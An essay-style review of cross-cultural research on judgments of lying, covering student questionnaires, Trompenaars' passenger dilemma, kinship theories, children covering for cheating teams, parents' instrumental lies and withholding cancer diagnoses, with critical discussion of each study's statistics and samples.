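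The students were also judging imagined lies, and people may be bad at predicting their own feelings. If students in one country care more about making a good impression on the researcher, they will report more guilt and less willingness to lie, whatever they would really feel or do. The Americans in Bai's study do not fit this pattern, because they reported both more shame and more willingness to lie.

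The three studies are not independent pieces of evidence. Bai wrote the first and co-wrote the second, and Seiter and Bruschke thanked Bai, among others, for help with translation or data collection for the third. Teams that share members often share assumptions about which lies to describe and how to word them, so agreement between these studies would be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers. The apparent disagreement between Bai's dissertation and the 2002 questionnaire is more notable for the same reason.

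The students who filled in Bai's questionnaire in Tianjin are now in their forties. Only a small minority of young people in China went to university at the time, so these students were a more select group than Chinese students today. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the three questionnaires in both countries since 2015, so it is hard to know whether the differences have changed.

In January 2016, The Trusted Professional, a publication for accountants in New York, reported on research that found Chinese participants were less likely to use underhanded tactics when negotiating with an American company than with another Chinese one. The researchers suggested that stereotypes might explain this. Americans tend to see Chinese companies as less ethical in negotiations, and Chinese people tend to see American companies as more ethical, so each side may adjust its conduct to how ethical it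 expects the other to be.

For the Chinese participants, this is the opposite of what in-group loyalty would predict. But a negotiator from another Chinese company is usually a stranger and a rival as well as a compatriot, and nationality may not be the group membership that matters most in a negotiation. Underhanded tactics also include more than lies. If the researchers' explanation is right, how honest the liar expects the target to be matters more than whether the target is an outsider. People might then be stricter about deceiving some foreigners than about deceiving their compatriots, and more lenient about deceiving other foreigners. Humrich, however, found that giving the target a Chinese or a German name made no difference to how acceptable Chinese and German students thought a lie was, perhaps because a name alone does not create any particular expectation of honesty.

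## Finland, Germany and a seven-country sample

Mealy and colleagues and Bai each compared one country with the United States, so their results might reflect something peculiar to Americans. *When is a lie acceptable?* (Cantarero, Szarota, Stamkou and colleagues, 2018) offers a check with a larger sample that included no Americans. It reports judgments from 1,345 students in Estonia, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. The researchers sorted lies by whether they helped the liar or someone else, and by whether they concerned private life or work.

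### Twenty-seven stories about person A

According to *When is a lie more of a lie?* (Cantarero and Szarota, 2017), each country's sample had between 169 and 211 students, about two thirds of them women. The students read 27 stories in which "person A" misleads "person B", and the researchers never used the word "lie" to describe what A did. In one selfish story, A gets out of helping B by claiming to have a fever. In one of the stories about helping others, A tells a supervisor that a colleague who is late for work has gone to the toilet. The students rated A's behaviour on 7-point scales, including one from acceptable to unacceptable.

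On a scale reversed so that higher numbers mean more acceptable, lies for others averaged 3.77 and lies for oneself 2.58. The midpoint is 4, so even lies for others were rated slightly unacceptable on average. The gap of 1.19 points is a little more than one standard deviation of the students' ratings.

The selfish and helpful lies in this comparison came from different stories, which could differ in other ways too. To address this, Cantarero and Szarota ran a second experiment with two versions of each of four stories, and gave 117 Polish students either the selfish or the helpful versions. In one story, a woman tells someone she has known for years that a dress is ugly, although she likes it. In the selfish version she wants to buy the dress herself, and in the helpful version she has already bought it as a present for the other woman. The lie and the person who hears it are the same in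 both. The students rated how good the behaviour was, giving the helpful versions 4.12 and the selfish ones 2.55. The seven-country gap is on a different question, but this gap of 1.57 points makes it unlikely that the seven-country result comes only from the choice of stories.

### A gap of 0.05

In the seven-country sample, lies in private life received an average rating of 3.15 and lies at work 3.20. This small difference is statistically detectable because every student rated both kinds of lie, so subtracting one of a student's averages from the other cancels out the student's general strictness.

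Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure) and about 1,140 students entered the analysis, as the published test roughly implies. The average difference then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.5/√1140, or about 0.015. A gap of 0.05 is more than three times as large, so it would rarely arise by chance, but it is only about one twenty-fourth of the gap between lies for others and lies for oneself.

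The article also reports eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, as 0.02 for the beneficiary and 0.01 for the setting. These figures suggest effects of similar size, but they are hard to reconcile with the averages. If half of a set of ratings averages more than one standard deviation above the other half, that difference alone should account for over a fifth of the variation. The researchers' model may have included other variables that changed the calculation. The averages are easier to interpret, and they show a much larger effect for the beneficiary than for the setting.

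The gap between settings is so small partly because it combines two differences in opposite directions. The students found lies for others more acceptable in private life than at work, and lies for oneself more acceptable at work than in private life. Cantarero and colleagues found this interaction statistically significant. In the table, the averages in the last row and column are published, and the four ratings inside are invented to fit them.

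| Who gains | Private life | Work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 3.82 | 3.72 | 3.77 |
| The liar | 2.48 | 2.68 | 2.58 |
| Average | 3.15 | 3.20 | |

In this example, the setting changes the rating of a helpful lie by 0.10 points in one direction and that of a selfish lie by 0.20 in the other, so the average changes by only 0.05. Other ratings would also fit the published averages, and the changes could be larger. Whatever the exact ratings, the setting must affect selfish lies about 0.10 points more than helpful ones. The setting therefore matters more than the average gap suggests, but its effect would have to be much larger to be comparable to the effect of who benefits from the lie.

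If people expect more care from those in their private lives than from colleagues, the pattern fits DePaulo and Kashy's point that a kind lie can show that the liar cares.

### Are colleagues distant people?

Private life and work are only rough stand-ins for close and distant relationships. Someone's best friend may be a colleague, and she may lie about her private life to a neighbour she barely knows. Even the people in the work stories usually know each other, so the stories don't test how people judge lies to strangers.

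The workplace setting also introduces factors that have little to do with closeness. In the story about the late colleague, the target is a supervisor, who has authority over the liar, and the beneficiary is a third person. Students may condemn this lie because it deceives a boss, or excuse it because they admire loyalty to a colleague. In another "other-oriented" story, A has secretly planned a romantic evening but tells B, who has already arranged to see friends, that there were no plans, so B is both the target and the beneficiary. Averaging the two stories combines a lie meant to benefit the person deceived with one meant to benefit someone else.

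The figures of 1.19 and 0.05 therefore compare a clear difference in motive with an unclear difference in relationship. *Situational determinants of the acceptability of telling lies*, by Backbier and colleagues, varied the relationship directly and found that lies to a best friend and to an acquaintance were judged differently. A fair comparison would need stories that keep the motive fixed while the target changes, for example from a sister to a stranger. The seven-country data support only the narrower claim that who gains from a lie predicts its rating far better than whether the lie concerns home or work.

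### How much the seven countries differ

Whether students think a liar meant to help someone else seems similarly important to their judgments in all seven countries. The table shows two correlations that Cantarero and Szarota calculated for each country. The first is between thinking that the liars meant to help someone else and judging their behaviour good. The second is between thinking this and calling the behaviour a lie. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

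| Country | Students | Meant to help others, and good | Meant to help others, and a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 211 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Spain | 203 | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| Ireland | 169 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Estonia | 196 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Netherlands | 197 | 0.37 | −0.21 |
| Sweden | 169 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Poland | 200 | 0.42 | −0.20 |

The first correlation is positive everywhere and ranges from 0.30 to 0.42. If the true value were the same in all seven countries, correlations from samples of this size would typically span about 0.17 by chance, so this column gives no reason to think the countries differ. In five of the seven countries, students' judgments were not significantly related to how much the liar seemed to gain.

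These correlations use each student's average over all the stories. They show that students who saw more kindness in the stories were more lenient, but they don't necessarily show that each student was more lenient about the kinder stories. A habit of ticking low numbers could also have contributed, because the low end of the original scales meant "good", "definitely meant to help" and "definitely not a lie". A student who kept to that end would seem to see kind motives, approve of the behaviour and deny that it was a lie, whatever she thought of the stories. The Polish experiment is less open to this objection, because the researchers decided which students read the kind versions.

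The last column bears on a problem that the Ecuadorian research raised, that people may have different acts in mind when they rate "lying". All 27 stories were meant to depict lies, but students' average ratings of how much each one was a lie ranged from about 58% to 91%. The six stories that seemed least like lies were all helpful, and the seven that seemed most like lies were all selfish. In at least two countries, three of the helpful stories were rated below 50%. Someone asked in general how acceptable lying is may therefore think mainly of selfish lies, and seem stricter than she would be about many of the things she says herself.

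Some results suggest that the countries differ. Irish students' answers about selfish lies at work and selfish lies in private life formed a single group instead of two. *The effects of culture and moral foundations on moral judgments* (2021) examined lies to a supervisor among 1,176 students in the other six countries, which is exactly the size of the seven-country sample without its 169 Irish students. Higher power distance went with harsher judgments of these lies, whether selfish or told for others, and with a stronger belief that respect for authority is a moral matter. Once the researchers held that belief constant, power distance no longer predicted the judgments.

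This fits one of the explanations Mealy and colleagues gave for the strictness of their Ecuadorian students. But it applies only to lies told to a superior, and people in a hierarchical country could disapprove of deceiving a boss while tolerating lies to a stranger with no authority over them. Also, insofar as power distance describes countries, six countries provide only six values, no matter how many students took part.

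### Finland between China and the United States

Many researchers explain differences in judgments of lying by dividing countries into individualist and collectivist ones. In a student thesis at the University of Vaasa in Finland, Parrott (2012) tested that division by giving Finns the questionnaire that Seiter, Bruschke and Bai had used with Chinese and American students. Because Finland is an individualist country, Parrott expected the Finns to answer more like the Americans than like the Chinese. Parrott also expected them to find lying less acceptable overall than either group did.

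Neither prediction was correct, because the Finns' average fell midway between the other two. Parrott concluded that individualism and collectivism did not adequately predict the ratings.

The Finns' midway average is roughly what the theory would predict from Hofstede's individualism scores. In the figures that researchers commonly used at the time, the United States scored 91, Finland 63 and China 20, which puts Finland about three fifths of the way from China to the United States. The results for motive are harder to explain. If individualism alone determined the ratings, the Finns should have been about three fifths of the way towards the Americans for good and bad motives alike, but they were closer to the Chinese when the motive was good.

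If the groups' ratings were close together, a small chance difference could have produced that shift. The Finnish ratings may also be a decade apart from the Chinese and American results, which appeared in 2002, and attitudes could have changed in that time. Parrott's results are best read as evidence against sorting countries into two types, though a finer measure of culture might do better.

### A German or a Chinese name

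Humrich, in a student thesis at the University of Twente, varied whether the target of a lie was a compatriot by giving the target a German or a Chinese name. Neither Parrott nor Cantarero and colleagues varied this. In Humrich's online survey, 62 German and 66 Chinese students rated the acceptability and morality of white lies and self-serving lies in 12 scenarios.

There was no sign that German or Chinese students judged a lie differently when the name was a compatriot's rather than a foreigner's. The motive for the lie did affect how acceptable they found it, and the size or direction of that effect differed between the two nationalities.

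The evidence for the second half of that result is much weaker than for the first, because a sample this small can miss a real difference. If about 64 students read each kind of name, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is the square root of 2/64, or 0.18 standard deviations. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or half a standard deviation. If people found lies to foreigners more acceptable by 0.3 standard deviations, a study of this size would miss the difference about 60% of the time.

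Detecting a difference between the German and Chinese students' gaps is harder still. Each of the four groups (Germans reading German names, Germans reading Chinese names, and so on) had only about 32 students, and the standard error for comparing the two gaps is twice as large, about 0.35. One nationality's gap would have to exceed the other's by about one standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest effect in the seven-country sample, the difference between selfish and helpful lies, was only slightly bigger than that.

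The cue was also slight, since a reader can easily miss a name in a short scenario, particularly when she is thinking about what the liar did. Even if she notices that the name is foreign, she may imagine a classmate or colleague whom she would count as one of her own people. Students might respond quite differently to a target whose group had treated theirs badly.

Other theses from Twente gave different answers. Schmerge found lies to outsiders more acceptable, and Venhorst found no difference. Klein expected people with strong collectivist attitudes to be more accepting of lies to outsiders, but found them more accepting of lies to their own group. This may be because people often tell white lies within their group to keep the peace, and participants who value harmony may have had these in mind. Klein recommended that later studies separate the types of lie more clearly. The Twente theses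 cannot show whether nationality changes how people judge a lie to an outsider. That would require studies that separate the types of lie and have samples large enough to compare the gap between judgments of in-group and outsider lies across countries.

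## Lying to outsiders to protect one's own people

A person who would not lie to an outsider for her own gain may still do so out of loyalty, to protect a friend or relative. Cantarero and colleagues averaged such lies with other helpful lies, but other researchers have studied them separately by asking people what they would say if one of their own people needed protecting.

### Hiding a group member's poor performance

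Bessarabova (2014), in *The effects of culture and situational features on in-group favoritism*, asked Americans and Russians to imagine that a member of their own group had performed badly, and looked at whether they gave a false answer to hide it. Bessarabova also varied whether the importance of the target and the importance of the outcome were high or low, and each participant responded to only one of the four resulting versions.

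In a hypothetical case, an engineer's teammate has botched part of a design, and either the head of the company or a clerk in another department asks the engineer how the work went. The answer might decide whether the teammate keeps his job or only whether he gets a bonus. The head of the company is riskier to deceive and may seem to deserve more respect. Higher stakes can make the lie seem more or less justified, because the teammate has more to lose but the company also suffers more if it keeps relying on him. A study that varies both the listener and the stakes can show whether Russians and Americans differ in their general readiness to cover for someone, or only when a lot depends on the answer.

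Most of the Russian participants gave a false answer. The study's abstract does not give the share of Americans who did, so the Russian majority is little evidence of a cultural difference. If 60% of Russians and 55% of Americans lied, for example, the two groups would hardly differ. The abstract also reports that the cultures justified the deceit differently, but it does not explain how. The reasons matter because one engineer may lie out of duty to his teammate, and another because he thinks the question is none of the clerk's business.

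The Russians probably do not simply have a different idea of lying. Participants had to give an answer themselves, so the result depends less on how they understand the word "lie". Reins and colleagues also found that Russian and English speakers largely agreed on whether someone can lie without saying anything false.

In *Cultural differences in deception*, Aune and Waters (1994) compared Samoans' and North Americans' motives for deceiving. Samoans were readier to deceive out of concern for their family or group, while North Americans were readier to do so when they considered a matter private or wanted to spare the target's feelings. Which group appears more willing to deceive therefore probably depends on which motives a researcher asks about.

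People in different countries seem to recognise much the same motives for lying. *Toward a Pan-cultural Typology of Deception Motives* (2016) used accounts from 448 people in Egypt, Guatemala, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United States, who described a lie they had told or been told. From these, the researchers built a single list of motives that applied across the five countries. Some of the samples were small (only 29 people in Egypt), so the list may miss motives that are common in one place. But it suggests that cultures differ less in their reasons for lying than in how much weight they give each reason.

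### The passenger's dilemma

The best-known question about lying for a friend comes from the American sociologists Stouffer and Toby. You are riding in a car driven by a close friend, who hits a pedestrian. He was going at least 35 miles per hour where the limit is 20, and you are the only witness. His lawyer says that if you testify under oath that he was keeping to the limit, it could spare him a heavy penalty. Respondents say whether the friend has a definite right, some right or no right to expect this of them, and whether they would do it.

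In *Riding the Waves of Culture*, a book for international managers, Trompenaars (1997) uses the dilemma to compare countries. He calls people universalists if they put rules that apply to everyone first, and particularists if they put their obligations to people they know first. He writes that each group tends to find the other untrustworthy. Universalists think particularists will always help their friends, and particularists say of universalists that "they would not even help a friend".

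Trompenaars used two other dilemmas. In one, a journalist has to review a bad restaurant in which a close friend has invested all her savings. In the other, a doctor working for an insurance company examines a friend who wants more cover, and has a few minor doubts about his health. The table gives the percentage in each country who sided with the rule over the friend.

| Country | Testimony about the driver's speed | Restaurant review | Medical report for the insurer |
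|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |
| United States | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| Russia | 44 | 47 | 29 |
| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |

Americans and Chinese people differ by 46 points on the testimony, 16 on the review and zero on the medical report. Someone who asked only about the testimony would conclude that Americans put rules before friends and Chinese people do not, while asking only about the medical report would show no difference. The Czech results are more surprising, since most Czechs would not lie in court for a friend but three quarters would shade a medical report.

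So the answers depend heavily on whom the friend needs protecting from. Americans may make an exception for courts and oaths. Trompenaars suggests that the Japanese side with the insurer because the doctor works for it. If so, the company is part of the doctor's in-group, and refusing to help the friend is also a kind of group loyalty.

The dilemmas also differ in how clearly they involve a lie. Testifying that the car was going 20 miles per hour is a falsehood, but a reviewer can "go easy" on a restaurant by praising the bread and not mentioning the bad soup. The gap between countries may narrow partly because some people who would never state a falsehood for a friend would still leave something out.

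The percentages also only approximate the share of people who would tell the truth. Trompenaars counted respondents as universalists, who side with the rule, if they said the friend had no right to expect help, or if they said he had some right but they would still refuse. A passenger who thinks his friend has no right to ask but would lie for him anyway therefore counts as a universalist, while one who thinks the friend has a definite right but would be too frightened to lie in court counts as a particularist. When Trompenaars writes that two thirds of Venezuelans would lie to protect their friend, he is treating every particularist as a liar.

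According to Saylor Academy's *Trompenaars' Model of National Culture Differences*, the research covered 8,841 managers and employees in 43 countries, or about 200 per country. With samples of that size, two countries can differ by up to about ten points by chance. Chance could explain the gap between Russia and China on the testimony, but not the gap between either of them and the United States. However, people at companies that take part in such research may not be typical of their countries.

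Trompenaars' dilemma leaves out how badly the pedestrian was hurt, and some workshop participants wanted to know before they answered. A British woman said that the worse the injury, the less she would owe her friend. A French airline employee said that if the pedestrian was dead or seriously hurt, her friend would have an absolute right to her support. Trompenaars reports that universalists regularly became less willing to help the friend as the accident became more serious, while particularists became more willing. He gives no figures, but if he is right, the gap between countries would be wider for a fatal accident than for a minor one.

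### Cousin marriage and false testimony

Some researchers have tried to trace these differences to family structure. Most farming societies organised life around extended families and clans, often held together by marriage between cousins. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* that people who grow up in such dense networks learn obedience and loyalty to the group, and have less use for moral rules that apply equally to strangers. The medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, banned cousin marriage and so weakened these networks across much of Europe. If the theory is right, people in countries with less cousin marriage and longer exposure to that Church should be less willing to lie in court for a friend.

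The study included the passenger's dilemma, with results from 43 countries, among its 24 psychological measures. It used Spearman correlations, which compare how countries rank on two measures. As the theory predicts, willingness to lie for the friend correlated positively with the rate of cousin marriage (0.63) and negatively with centuries of exposure to the Western Church (−0.69). It had almost no correlation (−0.02) with exposure to the Eastern Church, which was less strict about marriage between relatives. This is consistent with Trompenaars' figures, in which the historically Orthodox countries range from Russia, where 44% sided with the rule, to Romania, where 88% did.

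The result was much weaker for the researchers' own kinship index, which combines preferences for cousin marriage with polygamy, clans, extended families living together, and marriage within the community. The index's correlation with willingness to lie was only 0.26, which is not statistically significant. Schulz and colleagues point out that the sample was small and mostly European, and that European countries differ little on the index. With 43 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.5, so this result neither supports the theory nor counts strongly against it.

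A more serious problem with treating family structure as the cause is that countries with little cousin marriage also tend to be richer and to have courts that work, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. People who expect a fair trial have less reason to shield a friend from one. Trompenaars raises the same point when he asks what happens if the law becomes a weapon in the hands of a corrupt elite. Schulz and colleagues controlled for geography in regressions on many of their measures, but not on the dilemma alone. They also compared regions within the same European country, which share a national government and laws, but those comparisons covered trust, fairness, conformity and individualism, not lying for a friend.

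A correlation between countries may not hold between individuals. *Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations* found that people in more collectivist cultures reported more deception, but individuals who behaved in more collectivist ways reported less.

The theory is also about families, while the dilemma is about a friend. Trompenaars remarks that universalists are tempted to take the other side as soon as they imagine their own father or daughter at the wheel. Americans may look impartial partly because the question is about a friend, whom they can bring themselves to refuse. *An Experimental Study of Kin and Ethnic Favoritism* supports this distinction between family and friends. In its game, a player could accept a payment from another player and then, at a cost to himself, do that player a favour that harmed a third person. People in all three countries favoured their relatives.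 Favouritism towards friends and members of the same ethnic group varied more between societies, and there was some evidence that it was related to kinship patterns. Nobody had to lie in the game, but the results suggest that the passenger's dilemma would show smaller differences between countries if the driver were a brother.

People who depend on their relatives benefit from protecting them. Beauchamp, who worked on the research with Schulz, stressed in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that weaker family ties are not better, because close families provide a financial safety net. Someone who gives his cousin away may lose his relatives' help with paying a hospital bill.

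The anthropologist Juliet du Boulay, who lived in a Greek mountain village in the 1960s, found that families competed for reputation and watched each other for signs of failure. Villagers lied to their neighbours to keep a family quarrel or a daughter's mistake from becoming gossip, and they regarded defending the household in this way as a duty. Michael Gilsenan, also an anthropologist, described a village in northern Lebanon where lying was closely tied to men's honour and to how they presented themselves to others. Village studies like these don't produce percentages that can be compared between countries, but du Boulay's shows that the outsider can be a neighbour the liar has known all her life.

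### Covering for a team that cheated

Some research, including a comparison of Chinese and Canadian children by Fu and colleagues, suggests that children who grow up in collectivist countries excuse lies for their group more readily than other children do, as would be expected if group loyalty made such lies more acceptable. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review these studies in *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*. They report that Canadian children rated lies for a group negatively, while Chinese children aged 7, 9 and 11 valued them more than selfish lies, a preference that grew with age.

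Kang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 96 children aged four and five at a kindergarten in central China. Each child hid a reward in one of two boxes and then told a partner where to look. In one game, a child who pointed to the wrong box kept the reward. In the other, doing so earned a reward for both children. Over four rounds, the children lied an average of 2.04 times when only they gained and 2.67 times when both did.

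The researchers call the second kind a collective lie, but unlike the lies in Bessarabova's scenario and the passenger's dilemma, it deceives no outsider, because the partner who hears it also gains from it. These children were more willing to lie when the lie also helped someone else, but the result doesn't show whether they would deceive a third child for their partner's sake.

The results of a study by Sweet and colleagues suggest the opposite. *Are children from collectivist cultures more likely to say it's okay* (Jarrett, 2010) describes the study, in which nearly 400 children aged seven to eleven, about half from a city in eastern China and half from the United States, judged stories about a team that had cheated. Either a tug-of-war team had brought in extra friends or a drawing competition team had got help from older children, and a team member then lied about it or told the truth.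 The Chinese children found the lie less acceptable than the American children did.

The researchers suggested that the Chinese children had responded to "a more salient moral aspect of the situation", presumably the cheating. They did not conclude that the children were thinking as individualists. A lie that hides cheating protects the team, but it also secures the unfair win and harms the children who played by the rules. Someone who cares a great deal about her group may still think that these wrongs outweigh what she owes it.

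The wrong that a lie hides can reverse the order of two countries' ratings, as an invented example shows. Suppose children rate a lie by starting at 4 out of 7, adding points because it helps the group, and subtracting points for the wrong it hides. Children in country A add 2 points for loyalty and subtract 3 for cheating, while children in country B add 1 and subtract 1. If the lie hides only that the team drew badly, nothing is subtracted, and the ratings are 6 in A and 5 in B. If it hides cheating, the ratings are 3 in A and 4 in B. Children in A value loyalty more in both cases, but they look less loyal when the lie hides cheating because they also condemn cheating more.

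This may be why the Russian adults and the Chinese children seem to disagree. Performing badly is embarrassing but wrongs no one, so Bessarabova's participants could hide it without covering up an offence. The children are harder to reconcile with Trompenaars' particularists, who were more willing to lie as the friend's offence became more serious. The difference may lie in how much the wrongdoer would suffer if the truth came out. A worse accident makes the driver's conduct worse, but it also increases his punishment, so he needs his friend more, whereas a tug-of-war team that owns up loses only a prize. A serious wrong can therefore make a loyal person either less or more willing to lie.

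When asked why the character had lied or told the truth, children in both countries also tended to mention her own interests, such as wanting to win. A team member who lies about cheating shares in the victory, so many of the children saw the lie that the researchers designed to help the group as selfish rather than mainly loyal. The passenger in the car, by contrast, gains nothing except perhaps his friend's gratitude.

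Sweet and colleagues acknowledged that children in rural China might have answered differently, because Western influence is growing in the cities. Trompenaars' Chinese respondents were adults, but comparing the two studies can't show whether attitudes change with age, because the studies also involved different kinds of lies.

### Saying yes to "I would lie for him"

Someone asked whether she would lie for a friend compares the friend's claim to her protection with the claim of the people the lie would wrong. Her answer shows which claim she thinks is stronger, but not how strong she thinks either one is. Suppose people could rate both claims from 0 to 10, and that they lie whenever they rate the friend's claim higher. Anna rates her friend's claim 9 and the injured pedestrian's 8, so she lies. Ben rates his friend's claim 1 and the pedestrian's 2, so he tells the truth. Ben's answer would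 make his country look more universalist in Trompenaars' survey, although he cares far less about the pedestrian than Anna does.

More people in one country may say they would testify falsely for a friend because they care more about friends or because they care less about everyone else, and answers to the dilemma don't show which. Researchers could separate these reasons by also asking whether people would give the same false testimony for a driver they had never met. If 55% would lie for a friend and only 3% for an unknown driver, people in that country take false testimony seriously but make an exception for their friends. If 40% would lie for the unknown driver too, they may think little of oaths or of courts. Asking whether people would lie to strangers for their own gain would show how much protection strangers have when no friend is involved. The two kinds of lying may not go together.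 *We lie for those who are like us*, a report from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes experiments with real money in which people lied more to benefit their own group but were no more willing to cheat outsiders for themselves.

The passenger's dilemma is also complicated because a lie would deceive the court but harm the pedestrian, who may never hear the testimony. A passenger who thinks the judge is corrupt might swear that his friend was driving at 20 miles per hour, then visit the pedestrian in hospital and make his friend pay for her treatment. Another might tell the court the truth because he fears a perjury charge, and never think about the pedestrian again.

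## Lies told within the family

Within a family, people often lie to the person they want to protect. A mother tells her toddler that the sweet shop has closed, or a son tells his father that the shadow on the scan is an old scar. The passenger who swears that his friend was driving slowly, by contrast, deceives the court to protect his friend. The Ecuadorian and American students thought it more acceptable to lie to outsiders than to their own people, but many people defend these family lies, which they would have little reason to tell a stranger.

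### Parents who lie to their children

*Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) defines the practice as statements parents make to deceive their children in order to influence them. The psychologist Gail Heyman and two colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, when they showed American parents nine such statements. Of these parents, 78% said they had told their own children something similar, although 74% said they taught their children that lying is unacceptable, according to the American television programme Good Morning America. The parents most committed to teaching that lying is always wrong were no less likely to have told such lies.

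In *Instrumental lying by parents in the US and China*, Heyman, Hsu and colleagues (2013) gave 114 American and 85 Chinese parents a longer list of 16 lies meant to change a child's behaviour, four each about eating, leaving or staying somewhere, misbehaving and spending money. Parents said whether they had ever told their own child something similar, and rated how acceptable it is for a parent to tell each lie, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Among the Americans, 84% said they had told at least one of the lies, compared with 98% of the Chinese. The table gives the percentages for six of the lies.

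| What the parent says | American parents | Chinese parents |
|---|---|---|
| I will leave you here if you don't come now | 67.5 | 77.9 |
| We will come back for the toy another time | 47.8 | 61.6 |
| I have no money with me today | 32.7 | 62.8 |
| There is no more candy in the house | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| A kidnapper will come if you don't follow me | 17.5 | 67.4 |
| You will grow up short if you don't finish your food | 9.9 | 60.7 |

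The Chinese parents reported 15 of the 16 lies more often than the Americans did, with the lie about candy the only exception. Some of the widest gaps may reflect beliefs rather than lying. A parent may sincerely think that children who leave their food stay short, and Heyman and colleagues say that they included some statements with a basis in folk belief. The 30-point gap for the lie about having no money is harder to explain this way, since parents usually know whether they have brought any.

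Heyman and colleagues write that a larger proportion of Chinese parents approved of these lies, but the figures they give are average ratings of 2.3 in China and 2.0 in the United States, both below the midpoint of 3. Most parents had told the kind of lies that parents, on average, thought rather bad, and some explained why they lied. One said that she lied about what a shop sold because "it saves time and anxiety and isn't hurting them". Others described lying as a last resort with a child who would not listen.

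The Chinese parents were stricter than the Americans about lies that children tell, such as blaming the cat for eating the cookies. They gave these lies an average rating of 1.5, against 1.8 from the Americans. Parents' lies were rated higher than children's by 0.8 points in China and 0.2 in the United States. A general tendency to give high ratings cannot explain this, because the Chinese parents rated parents' lies higher than the Americans did but children's lies lower. Heyman and colleagues suggest that a stronger emphasis on obedience and social cohesion makes Chinese parents readier to lie for those ends. If so, lying to someone lower in the family hierarchy is more acceptable than lying to someone higher. But the lies also differ in purpose, since the parents wanted to be obeyed and the children mostly wanted to hide something or show off.

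Americans were more lenient about stories of the Tooth Fairy, Santa Claus and similar figures, with an average of 3.0 against 2.6. Several American parents said these were not lies at all, so part of the difference may again come from what people count as a lie.

Graduates made up 77% of the American parents and 29% of the Chinese, which probably narrowed the gap in lying between the two samples. On average, Chinese graduates had told lies on 3.88 of the four topics and other Chinese parents on 3.15, while education made no difference among the Americans, who averaged 2.4. If 77% of the Chinese parents had been graduates, their average would have been about 3.7 (0.77 × 3.88 + 0.23 × 3.15) instead of 3.4.

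Heyman and colleagues recount Brown's observation that Tzeltal-speaking Mayan farmers in southern Mexico often lied to their children to influence them. The farmers did not consider this a moral problem, because they expected everyone to lie at times out of self-interest. Their leniency about lying extends well beyond the family.

### Other people's children

Heyman and colleagues asked only about parents and their own children, so their results cannot show whether people excuse these lies because they are told to family or because they are told to children. *Big Little Lies*, a conference poster by Tucker, Kok and colleagues, comes closer to separating the two. The researchers asked 320 Dutch and 405 American adults how likely they would be to tell the truth to an adult friend or to a friend's seven-year-old in five situations, including receiving a disappointing present and giving an opinion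 on a badly done assignment.

Both nationalities were more willing to tell the truth to the adult than to the child, and the Dutch were more truthful overall. The Dutch were especially direct when the child liked a song or a sports team that the participant did not. But neither nationality nor the giver's age made much difference to how truthful participants were about a disappointing present.

Adults therefore spare the feelings of children who are not their own, which suggests that people judge parents' lies leniently partly because the lies are told to children. The study cannot show how much of this leniency is due to the family relationship, because Tucker and colleagues did not ask parents what they would say to their own child in the same situations. They found that Dutch parents were more willing than other Dutch adults to be honest with someone else's child about a difference in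 taste, but American parents and non-parents did not differ on this.

Parents usually defend lying to their children by saying that it does no harm or that the child benefits. Setoh and colleagues review studies in which people whose parents had lied to them more also lied more to their parents and were less well adjusted. These findings cast doubt on the parents' defence but do not prove harm, because a difficult child may provoke more lies, and a parent with little self-control may lie more and also do other things that upset children. Setoh and colleagues also point out that most studies do not separate lies that protect a child's feelings from lies meant to frighten a child into obeying. How often parents lie may matter as well. In one American study they cite, 90% of young adults said their parents had lied to them, but only 5% said it had happened often.

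### Keeping a diagnosis from a patient

Adults also lie to adult relatives to protect them, most seriously when someone is dying. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, then asked whether the doctor should tell the patient, whether the doctor should tell the family, and who should decide about life support. The table shows the percentages who thought the patient should be told or should decide.

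| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Let the patient decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88 | 63 | 60 |
| European American | 87 | 69 | 65 |
| Mexican American | 65 | 48 | 41 |
| Korean American | 47 | 35 | 28 |

In every group, at least 90% thought that the doctor should tell the family the truth, but many Korean Americans and Mexican Americans thought that only the family should hear it.

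These percentages measure support for telling the patient, not for lying, since a doctor who says nothing to a patient who does not ask has told no lie. But silence is hard to keep up because someone has to explain the hospital visits and the tablets, so families who begin by withholding the diagnosis often end up lying about it. In *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (2026), an interview study of Chinese patients' relatives, family members described how hard it became to give a plausible reason for new treatment when the cancer spread or came back.

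Ethnicity predicted the answers better than education, income or age did, but answers also varied considerably within groups. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers wanted the doctor to tell the patient about the cancer, compared with 60% of the rest. Among Korean Americans, 25% of those aged 81 or over wanted this, compared with 52% of the younger ones. The researchers recruited only at senior centres in one urban area, and all the Korean Americans scored low on the measure of how far they had adopted American ways. Their answers may not have matched those of Koreans in Korea, even in 1995.

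Customs can also reverse quickly. Blackhall and colleagues note that in 1961 about 90% of American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer, but by 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. The European Americans they interviewed were young adults when American doctors routinely withheld cancer diagnoses, a practice that many of the Korean Americans still preferred.

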